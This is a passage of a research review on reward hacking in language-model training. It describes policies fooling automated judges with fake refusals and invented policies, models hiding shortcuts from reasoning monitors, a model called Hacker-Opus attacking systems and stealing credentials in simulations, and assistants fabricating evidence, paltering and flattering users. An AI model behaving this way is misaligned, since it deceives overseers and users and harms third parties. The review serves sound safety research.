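The true-reward line stayed flat even though the model had mostly stopped giving valid answers. Before training, the model answered 50% of 320 test questions correctly and 40% wrongly, and gave no valid answer to the remaining 10%, for an average true reward of 0.10. After training, it answered 7% correctly and 4% wrongly, and gave no valid answer to 89%, for an average of about 0.03. Guessing and never answering both score about zero on this scale, so the change from one to the other barely showed in the log.

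The instructions told the model to put "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" at the end, and the software stopped every output at 256 tokens. But the formula rewarded length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits within that limit. Outputs grew from 136 tokens early in training to an average of 250 in the second half, so the limit probably cut many off before they reached a conclusion. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet say how far the model also learned to avoid committing itself. They prove that never answering is optimal under their formula, but answering scores the same when the text is equally long and has as many citations, and the token limit breaks that tie. Running the trained model again with a higher token limit would settle how far it learned to avoid answering.

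It is also unclear how much legal skill the model kept after training. When the trained model answered, it was right 66% of the time, up from 56% before training, but that figure is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, its accuracy when it answered fell from 54% to one in five.

We can learn little from this experiment about how a fairly good judge fails, because the formula never measured correctness and any reader would notice that the answer was missing. It also used only one model, one run and one set of weights. But it does show that a large drop in accuracy can accompany a small KL divergence. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the KL divergence rose to just 0.007.

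The researchers' "Confidence Theater Score", which they designed to flag answers that look expert whether or not they are right, also failed. It mostly measured length, so after training nearly every answer scored close to the maximum, and the score could no longer separate good answers from bad. A check on the form of citations failed too, passing all 12 case names that the researchers extracted from the trained model's answers, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times.

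### Judges that reason before they score

A language model that reads the whole answer should detect a missing conclusion, but it has biases of its own. Like earlier reward models, it can favour length, a confident tone and appeals to authority. Gao and colleagues had already seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. A newer approach has the judge reason at length before giving a score, in the hope that this will reduce such biases.

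*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) tested this with the design of the 2022 study. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before answering. It scored answers to a wide range of everyday requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, either directly or after writing out reasoning learned from the gold judge. They then trained three small language models against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

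When judges scored directly, most policies reached the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while the gold judge's scores for them followed the earlier pattern of rising and then falling. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, as in 2022, but neither the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. This would count as success by the standard of the 2022 study, where the gold score is the truth by definition.

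Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 outputs from the policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and found that they all used the same strategy, which the gold judge scored highly. For example, when a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the model replied that platform policy forbade it to write any text. It then added a line announcing the end of the response, a note saying that the refusal was correct and well explained, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for.

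The invented policy exploits a judge's tendency to defer to rules, and the self-praise exploits its tendency to defer to confident verdicts. The researchers had seen such attempts in early trials and had warned the judge about them in its instructions. They rewrote those instructions several more times to target this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy won about 90% of the creative writing comparisons, which placed it above Gemini 2.5, but only 39% of those on hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained against a judge that compares answers in pairs, won 91% on creative writing and 86% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. Its outputs added made-up requirements to the user's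 request that its own answer met and the rival's might not, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. The benchmark adjusts these win rates for style, such as length and formatting. Without the adjustment, the second policy won more than 95% of the time.

The two other base models scored lower on the benchmark, so not every policy finds the exploit. Still, the 2022 curves left out this kind of manipulation, and it came from a policy far smaller than the judges it fooled.

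Ordinary tests of the judges did not predict how training would turn out. For each judge, the table shows its agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the result of training against that judge.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores directly | 87.8 | falls |
| 14B, scores directly, with the gold judge's marking criteria | 89.7 | falls |
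| 8B, reasons, but never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | falls |
| 8B, reasons briefly (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | falls |
| 4B, reasons at length | 85.9 | rises |
| 8B, reasons at length (about 980 tokens) | 89.3 | rises |

The 4B judge agreed with the gold judge less often than the 14B judges did, yet only the policies trained with it kept scoring well with the gold judge. Unlike the other judges, those in the last two rows had learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning at length, and they may have picked up its blind spots along with its standards. A policy trained with a judge that scores directly can exploit errors the gold judge doesn't share. Reasoning like the gold judge leaves fewer of these errors, so the policy ends up exploiting the ones both judges make. If this explanation is right, reasoning made the training judge more like the gold judge without bringing either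 closer to what users wanted.

This complicates evaluation, because developers often check a model trained on one judge with a stronger one, and here a stronger judge from the same company as the gold judge approved of refusals to do the task. Reading a sample of outputs exposed the problem at once, but only because a refusal to write an essay is obviously useless. A quick reading might not reveal a subtle error in a long proof. The mathematics runs of Kenton and colleagues, which belong with the debate experiments, have an answer key to catch such errors.

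### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Policies also reason in writing before they answer, and developers use these notes to catch cheating. A policy that plans to special-case the tests instead of fixing the program often says so in its notes. If developers penalise such plans during training, the monitor that reads the notes becomes another judge that the policy is trained to satisfy. Developers want the policy to stop taking shortcuts, but the monitor can only measure whether the notes mention them.

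Google estimated the effect of training on a model's written reasoning by analysing an existing run that had included such training (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

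If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80, or about a tenth. The vocabulary fell much more than that, so anyone who judged the run by it would have concluded that the model was cheating far less.

In a comparable run where the training signal no longer covered the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model. At the end, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts, so a monitor would still have been somewhat useful.

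The forum post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* recounts a similar case from 2025, in which OpenAI researchers rewarded a model for hacking while punishing it for reasoning explicitly about hacking. The model learned to hack in ways that their monitors missed.

A model can also stop mentioning its shortcuts even when nobody penalises it for mentioning them. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues put hints into questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, and rewarded the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. This amounts to training against a judge that always defers to authority. After ordinary reinforcement learning, 88% of responses exploited the hint without admitting it. Teaching the model before reinforcement learning to say when a hint had influenced it cut this share to 6%, though this method does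 not train the model to resist hints. Training the model beforehand to resist them instead raised the share from 88% to 99%.

Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. In a review of the report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that indirect pressure may still be making written reasoning less informative. According to the review, Argon can often evade a monitor of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, though it then performs worse on hard tasks.

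### Does the habit spread beyond graded tasks?

All of these failures happened on the tasks that the judge or grader was scoring. A more serious worry is that rewarding a model for cheating on those tasks makes it less trustworthy everywhere.

Qi, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026). They trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's large models, on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. An environment here is a task with an automatic grader, and a hackable one lets a model earn the reward without doing the task as intended. Anthropic normally works to find and fix such flaws. The researchers wanted to see what a realistic training run might produce without that work, and they named the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

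Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in training and went much further in simulated tests. In one, the researchers told it that it had access to the real internet but everything outside the exercise was off limits. It attacked other people's systems anyway, even after describing them as real. Another test recreated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. In that test, Hacker-Opus stole credentials, moved through the computer cluster, looked for the answer key on Hugging Face and tried to take over the grader. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

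When a test contained no clear grader and no way to earn a high reward by misbehaving, the same model appeared well aligned. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task. They describe it as pursuing reward within a single episode, and its written reasoning, which often refers to satisfying the grader, fits that description.

This evidence suggests that the habit spreads widely from one graded task to others, including ones with far more serious consequences, but hardly at all to situations without a visible grader. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a forum discussion, quotes a study with a similar result. In that study, a model that had learned to hack its training tasks showed no broader misalignment when tested on part of an existing set of tests for it.

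This is reassuring only to the extent that settings with a grader are clearly distinct from settings without one. A software agent working in a company also sees tests, checklists and reviewers, and it may treat any of them as a grader. The pattern also makes the problem hard to detect. Qi and colleagues report that ordinary alignment evaluations barely distinguish Hacker-Opus from a well-behaved model, because they seldom include a grader to please.

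The paper describes reward hacking in training as only a plausible risk factor behind the real incidents. Comparing the model with its earlier version can't by itself separate the effect of hackable tasks from that of extensive further reinforcement learning. The attacks took place in simulations, and the experiment covers one model.

Smaller experiments support the finding that reward hacking spreads from mild to serious cases. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after a model was trained on examples of hacks that did minor harm, its rate of successful hacking on tasks where hacking did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of hacks that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. The tasks were all artificial and similar in structure, which makes this transfer easier.

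The tendency also differs between model families, so results from one can't be assumed to hold for others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. After training on some of the exploits, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models hacked more often on problems with exploits they hadn't seen. Qwen 3 models did so only when the researchers explicitly asked them to hack.

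The security company Gray Swan measured how often released models cheated when acting as agents in 25 scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each had a rate of 4.1%, and models from several other companies had rates of 10% or more. Gray Swan argues that the target should be very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent with 50 opportunities a day would cheat about once every two or three days at a rate of 0.8%, and about twice a day at 4.1%.

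## Does training on human approval teach models to convince people of wrong answers?

A person would have rejected the useless refusals that fooled the automated judges. Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) reported that RLHF can also produce wrong answers that people accept. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code and argued that flaws in the training set-up probably caused much of the effect.

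### How the original study tested people

Wen and colleagues hired 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the reading task. Ten computing students who knew Python judged the programs. For each task, the researchers drew 250 questions and showed evaluators outputs from before and after RLHF, without saying which was which. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. They had three minutes per question and could see the passage throughout. Those judging programs had ten minutes and could write tests and run the code.

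The researchers trained the reading policy from Llama-2-7B in two separate runs. One used a task-specific reward model trained to predict people's verdicts on answers with arguments, using verdicts from an earlier study of debate. The other used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts. The researchers rewarded the programming policy for passing the two easiest tests.

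RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The evaluators' verdicts changed much more:

| Task and training score | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

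The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rates before and after are measured on the same questions. An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than guessing.

If the share of correct outputs stays fixed, half the sum of the changes in approval and error is the extra approval that went to wrong outputs. This is because accepting one more wrong output raises both figures, while accepting one more right output raises approval and lowers errors by the same amount. For programs, the extra approval of wrong outputs is about 14 points, nearly the whole increase. For questions with the general reward model, it is 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the task-specific model, approval of wrong answers rose by about 10.8 points and approval of right answers fell by about 4.8.

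Error rates rose for most individual evaluators (71% and 76% in the two reading runs, and 90% of those judging programs), so a few gullible people do not explain the result. Evaluators also tried just as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on questions in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. When the researchers instead trained a policy directly on correctness, it became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect score caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

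### What the trained models did differently

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more plausible than the untrained model's, which were often nonsense. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The untrained model also tended to contradict itself, for instance by defending answer A at the start and answer B at the end. Training removed many of these contradictions, which had helped hurried readers notice that something was wrong.

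Something similar happened with the programs. Evaluators often look first for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of them. It also wrote less readable code, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed, although training had never included those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but all of the evaluator's. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

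Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the wrong outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified the bad code of a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs when it saw a trigger. Their probe did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. This may be because the sleeper agent had learned when to produce flaws, whereas a model that simply makes a mistake has no internal sign that its output is wrong.

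### What the re-examination found

Chandna and colleagues originally meant to build on the study, and they reproduced its training result on the reading task. But each of their trained policies gave one letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The published pre-RLHF model already answered B in 88.5% of cases. These patterns led them to read the code closely.

Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the policy, although the passages average about 5,000. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, but the limit in the code was 482. They asked GPT-4o whether each shortened passage still contained enough information to settle the question, and its answer was no for 86% to 89% of them. The reward model received none of the passage, only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument.

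A policy in this position could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have identified it anyway. Training could therefore mainly improve how convincing the argument sounded. Inventing a quotation also carried no risk, because the reward model had nothing to compare it with.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's output to 384 tokens. A tight limit favours dense code, which could explain part of the loss of readability. But Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the effect on programs.

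The researchers then ran a corrected version of the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, which required a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, that accepts much longer inputs. They also had the policy reason before answering, and told the reward model not to trust quotations unless they matched the passage. Training now raised accuracy as well as the score. Accuracy reached about 70%, up from a starting point given as 49% in one part of the critique and 36% in another. In the original set-up, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

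A further run kept the new model and instructions but again left out the passage. Accuracy hardly rose above chance, which shows how much the passage matters. But reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define as the score rising while accuracy falls, did not return. This undercuts their statement that the missing passage was entirely responsible for the hacking. The older model or the older instructions must have contributed. This definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the original concern, because it excludes a policy that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays at chance.

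### The reply, and what is left of the finding

Wen's team replied in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. They called their experiment a "model organism", a model that researchers give a flaw in order to study it, and said the reward models' weaknesses were part of the design. They had not told the policy to deceive anyone or rewarded deception as such. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document, and pointed out that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short.

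The reply is fair about intent but less convincing about realism, because the paper presented its method as a standard RLHF pipeline without mentioning the missing text. A reader with three minutes can still look up a quotation. In the earlier studies Wen's team cited as precedents, judges who lacked the passage had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

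The measurements on people still stand. Evaluators who had the passage, a fixed amount of time and a reason to get it right accepted many more wrong answers from a policy trained on a score computed without the passage. So persuasive habits that a policy learns from a judge that can't check anything can also work on people who can check a little. The reading experiment no longer supports the broader claim that standard RLHF produces these habits by default. When the policy could find the right answer and the reward model could identify it, training mostly taught the policy to answer correctly.

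Nobody has yet shown the corrected policy's answers to people, so we don't know whether its remaining errors are harder to spot, which can happen even when a policy becomes more accurate. Nobody has rerun the programming task with the flaws removed either, so that result is weaker than it looked but has not been shown to be wrong. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from their users. They question how much it happens in the more usual kind of RLHF, where developers pay annotators to compare answers.

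### When the model knows the truth and the customer doesn't

An experiment in a simulated online shop avoids the main flaw of the reading experiment, because the model has the information it needs. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b as shopping assistants. A customer wants a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and chooses among three products. The assistant sees a table of all the products' features, while the customer sees at most the prices. After the conversation, the customer decides what to buy and rates the service before finding out whether the product has the feature.

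The paper calls its baseline RLHF, but by the usual definition it is RLAIF, because another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers whose ratings trained the assistant. This model chose which of two conversations it preferred, and the researchers used 10,000 such comparisons for each kind of task. As training went on, the customers' satisfaction rose steadily, while the value of what they bought fell.

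Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined what these assistants had learned. They checked how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, depending on what it had in its table. These are the figures for Llama-3-8b:

| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
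| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the last row, the assistant had the correct information and usually contradicted it. The middle row is more like the reading experiment, since the assistant didn't have the information it needed to answer. It could have said so, as it usually did before training.

Outright false claims were only part of the change. The paper's title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. Liang and colleagues counted four forms of it in the shop conversations. Empty rhetoric, which sounds good but contains no information, increased by 39.8%; weasel words, vague phrases that avoid commitment, by 26.8%; unverified claims by 55.6%; and paltering, misleading someone with selected truths, by 57.8%. Over the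 same training, the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

In one example, the assistant misled a customer without stating a definite falsehood. The customer asked which of three televisions had an OLED screen. The table didn't specify the screen type for two of them, and the third was an ordinary LED model. Before training, the assistant said so. After training, it replied that the first two "could potentially deliver" deeper blacks and more vibrant colours, which are selling points of OLED screens.

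OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model, did the labelling. Liang and colleagues checked its labels against people's judgements in two studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants. It agreed with the majority 70% to 90% of the time, and always when at least 80% of the people agreed with each other. But the people often disagreed, scoring only 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The counts of rhetoric and weasel words are therefore weaker evidence than the table of false claims, which can be checked against the product data. The increases were also much smaller, about 4% to 10%, on two other sets of questions unrelated to the shop.

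To separate confusion from indifference, the paper compares what the assistant states with what it appears to believe. It estimates belief from the probability that the model assigns to "true" in a multiple-choice version of the question. If r is the correlation between these probabilities and the model's yes-or-no statements, then

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

An honest model scores close to 0 on the index. So does a consistent liar, because its statements also depend on its beliefs, only in reverse. A salesman who says yes to every question scores close to 1. After training, the index rose by 0.285, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had mainly stopped reporting the truth rather than lost track of it. Multiple-choice probabilities are only a rough guide to what a model believes, but the assistants were given the correct product data.

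The paper also estimates how much each form of misleading talk harms a buyer, on a scale where −1 is buying a product that lacks the required feature, 0 is buying nothing, and 1 is buying the cheapest product that has it. After training, the assistant paltered (misled with true statements) more often, and the loss associated with paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89. The loss associated with unverified claims stayed between 0.5 and 0.6.

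*RLHS* also ran a separate test with 200 human participants. Each used either an assistant trained on immediate ratings or one trained on ratings that simulated customers gave after learning how their purchase turned out. At the time of purchase, participants rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned whether their product met the requirement, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's stayed about the same, at 3.71. The average value to participants was −0.16 with the first assistant and 0.43 with the second, so those who used the first would, on average, have done better to buy nothing. Their satisfaction at the time of purchase had no significant correlation with what they got.

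This human test didn't include the assistant from before training, so it can't show how much people's ratings rose. It does show that an assistant trained to please a simulated customer also pleased real ones, and that most of the disappointment disappeared when the ratings came after the outcome. The customer's position explains a lot here because, unlike an annotator who can check an answer against a source, a shopper who depends on the assistant for every fact has almost no defence against false claims.

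### How a small bias among raters grows

People can also reward a wrong answer because it matches what they already think. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. For example, a user might tentatively suggest a wrong answer, and the model can either agree or correct them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces how raters' preferences between these two kinds of reply end up in the trained model. It cites earlier evidence that people tend to prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, even after researchers control for truthfulness and other qualities.

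Their analysis starts from the reweighted policy that exactly maximises the KL-penalised score. They write r for a reply's score and β for 1/τ, so a larger β means more optimisation pressure. For a user with a mistaken belief, it follows that

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × A / C

where A is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing replies and C is the same average over its correcting replies. Sycophancy increases exactly when A is greater than C. When β is small, this comes down to whether agreeing replies have the higher average score.

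Suppose raters choose the reply that agrees with a mistaken user 55% of the time, and that replies of each kind are otherwise equally good. A reward model fitted to these choices with the usual formula scores agreement log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, higher. If the starting model agrees with the user 30% of the time, the trained model agrees 34% of the time at β = 1, 54% at β = 5 and 76% at β = 10. Agreement rises even though the raters' preference stays the same, because each increase in β multiplies the odds of agreement again.

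The effect is smaller if the starting model is confident. If it agrees with the user only 1% of the time, the same bias raises that rate to about 7% at β = 10. This is one reason to expect sycophancy mainly on questions where the model is uncertain.

Strong optimisation can increase agreement even when agreeing replies score lower on average than corrections. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 1% are so charming that they score 3. Starting again from 30% agreement, training at β = 1 lowers the share to 16%. Training at β = 3 raises it to 64%, because stronger optimisation favours the rare charming replies much more heavily. A developer who tested only mild optimisation would wrongly conclude that training cures sycophancy.

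Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the usual formula fits the raters' choices, agreement gets a higher average score than correction exactly when the average log-odds in its favour are positive. Counting how often raters choose agreement is therefore not enough to measure their bias, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak preferences for agreement. For example, if raters prefer agreement 60 to 40 in nine comparisons out of ten and correction 99 to 1 in the tenth, they choose agreement 54% of the time overall. Yet the average log-odds are about −0.1, so the reward model learns to favour correction slightly.

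To see how common the problem is, the researchers added a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. Increasing n in best-of-n selection made the chosen answer more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest, so stronger selection helped on most prompts. The replies came from models that had been told to agree or to correct, and may not match what a model would write without those instructions.

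Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score whenever a reply agrees with a false belief:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(A / C))

This is the smallest correction, measured by KL divergence from the ordinary trained policy, that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level. In the 55% example, λ is 0.2 and agreement stays at 30%, whatever β is. The method doesn't remove sycophancy the starting model already had.

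Shapira and colleagues derived this penalty mathematically and did not train a model with it, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling. Using it requires a program that detects when a response agrees with the user. The penalty should also apply only when the user is wrong, which developers often can't check. A model could avoid the penalty by implying agreement instead of stating it, and Shapira and colleagues warn that optimisation may exploit the detector's errors.

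They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because an independent annotator may not share that person's mistake. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits the distinction Chandna and colleagues draw between annotators and users. When chatbot ratings come from the public, users are rating replies to their own prompts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

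On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published two statements about it over the following days. OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

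In its first statement, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In the second, on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies. It believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

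OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, and later called that the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured whether people liked the model, and the new reward signal had trained the model to be liked.

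This is the clearest case from a widely used product, and it doesn't depend on a simulated customer or a shortened passage. It is weaker evidence about the exact cause, because the update combined several changes, including ones to memory and training data, and OpenAI's statements did not include separate measurements of their effects. The statements also did not include a figure for how strongly users' ratings favoured agreement, so nobody outside the company can check the case against Shapira and colleagues' formula.

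### Ratings with no settled preference behind them

The raters discussed so far had a preference for the reward model to learn, even if it was for flattery. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some ratings don't express a preference at all. It draws on survey research from the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. They had no opinion but answered because they were asked.

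Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish this from two related problems. Some people form a preference on the spot, and a different wording or order would have produced another. Others have a stable view but understand the question differently. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The researchers accept that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, measure real preferences. They are concerned about questions of values, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral.

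They looked for signs of this in PRISM and PluriHarms, a second public collection of ratings. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would mostly have cancelled out, so a shift of this size suggests that the inconsistent ratings are biased in a particular direction. More data of the same kind would not correct this bias, and a reward model would learn it as if it were something people wanted.

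The result doesn't show that the remaining raters were right, because people can be consistent and still mistaken. Raters who give inconsistent answers may differ from the rest in other ways, so excluding them could also remove genuine opinions.

Raters with no view of their own could by themselves produce the bias in the sycophancy example. Suppose 10% of the ratings come from such people, who always pick the more agreeable reply, and the other 90% come from people who split evenly between agreement and correction. Agreement then wins 55% of the time, which was enough to take a model from 30% to 76%. Asking the same people again would not expose the 10%, because they would give the same answer. A better test would keep the two replies but reverse the user's stated opinion. Raters judging the facts would keep their choice, while those following the user would switch.

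## What do models learn when persuasion itself is rewarded?

People who rate an assistant's replies are supposed to reward good ones, though they sometimes reward flattery instead. When developers train a model to negotiate or sell, they can reward it only for changing the listener's mind. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such a reward in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* by training models to act as prosecutors in historical trials.

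The cases come from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and date from 1674 to 1913. Each has a fixed list of evidence, such as a constable's testimony, so the researchers could check which of the prosecutor's claims had support. They used 1,121 cases for training and kept 100 for testing. The prosecutor is a small open model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B. It reads the list and writes an argument of about 500 words. The juror, a larger model that never sees the list, reads the argument and reports a probability that the defendant is guilty. After three rounds, the prosecutor receives the reward

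r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × f

where μ₀ is the juror's probability of guilt at the start, μ₃ is the probability after the third round, and f is a score for following the required format. A neutral juror starts at 0.5. A stubborn juror starts at 0.1, with instructions to discount weak or merely rhetorical arguments.

The prosecutor always argues for conviction and no opponent replies, so this is a form of consultancy. The reward does not depend on whether the prosecutor's claims are true. Wei and colleagues told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented. They told the juror that the prosecutor might leave evidence out, but that any evidence it revealed was true.

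With the stubborn juror, Qwen3-4B's average belief shift rose over 100 training steps from 0.49 to 0.86, close to the maximum of 0.9. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Qwen3-8B started lower, at 0.37, and also reached 0.86. Qwen3-4B fabricated evidence in 73% of games after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn one. The stubborn juror demanded specific, well-supported proof but could not check it, which probably made invented details more valuable.

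One case concerned two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and the video could not have existed at the time. The prosecutor also told the juror that a written confession was legally enough to convict, and that the evidence raised the probability of guilt above 90%.

### Which arguments moved the juror

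To track such changes, Wei and colleagues had a language model check each game for 42 persuasion strategies, of which they classed 31 as legitimate and 11 as misaligned. Some misaligned strategies distort the facts, for example through false information or rumour. Others pressure the juror, such as by making threats or dictating what to believe. Doctoral students reviewed the model's labels for the misaligned strategies in 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. They saw the labels before deciding, which may have raised the agreement.

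The researchers then looked for strategies that correlated with larger belief shifts across 8,800 games. Because some cases are easier to prove and some prompts and models are more persuasive, they first subtracted these average differences. Three misaligned strategies had some of the strongest positive correlations: misrepresenting a real item of evidence, dictating the juror's belief, and inventing evidence. Several legitimate strategies also correlated positively, including logical argument and anchoring (giving the listener an early reference point).

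These correlations don't prove that the strategies caused the shifts, because a more detailed argument may use more strategies and also persuade for other reasons. The "legitimate" label is also broad enough to include time pressure and appeals to fear, guilt and the listener's existing beliefs, so an argument could pass the audit without helping the juror reach the right verdict.

Honest arguments could therefore earn a high reward too, but the reward did not favour them over dishonest ones. Suppose an invented witness and a careful inference from two real items of evidence would sway the juror equally. If the model invents a witness in one attempt in ten but finds the inference in one in a hundred, training has ten times as many chances to reinforce the invention. Honest material is also limited, since a weak case contains few items that point to guilt, but the prosecutor can always invent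 more.

### Were the fabrications lies or mistakes?

Wei and colleagues tested whether the models could recognise their own fabrications. They collected 100 invented claims from each of three stages of training and asked the model from each stage whether these claims were true. In one version, the model compared the claim with the evidence. In the other, it answered as the prosecutor mid-trial, after the judge had interrupted to demand a truthful answer.

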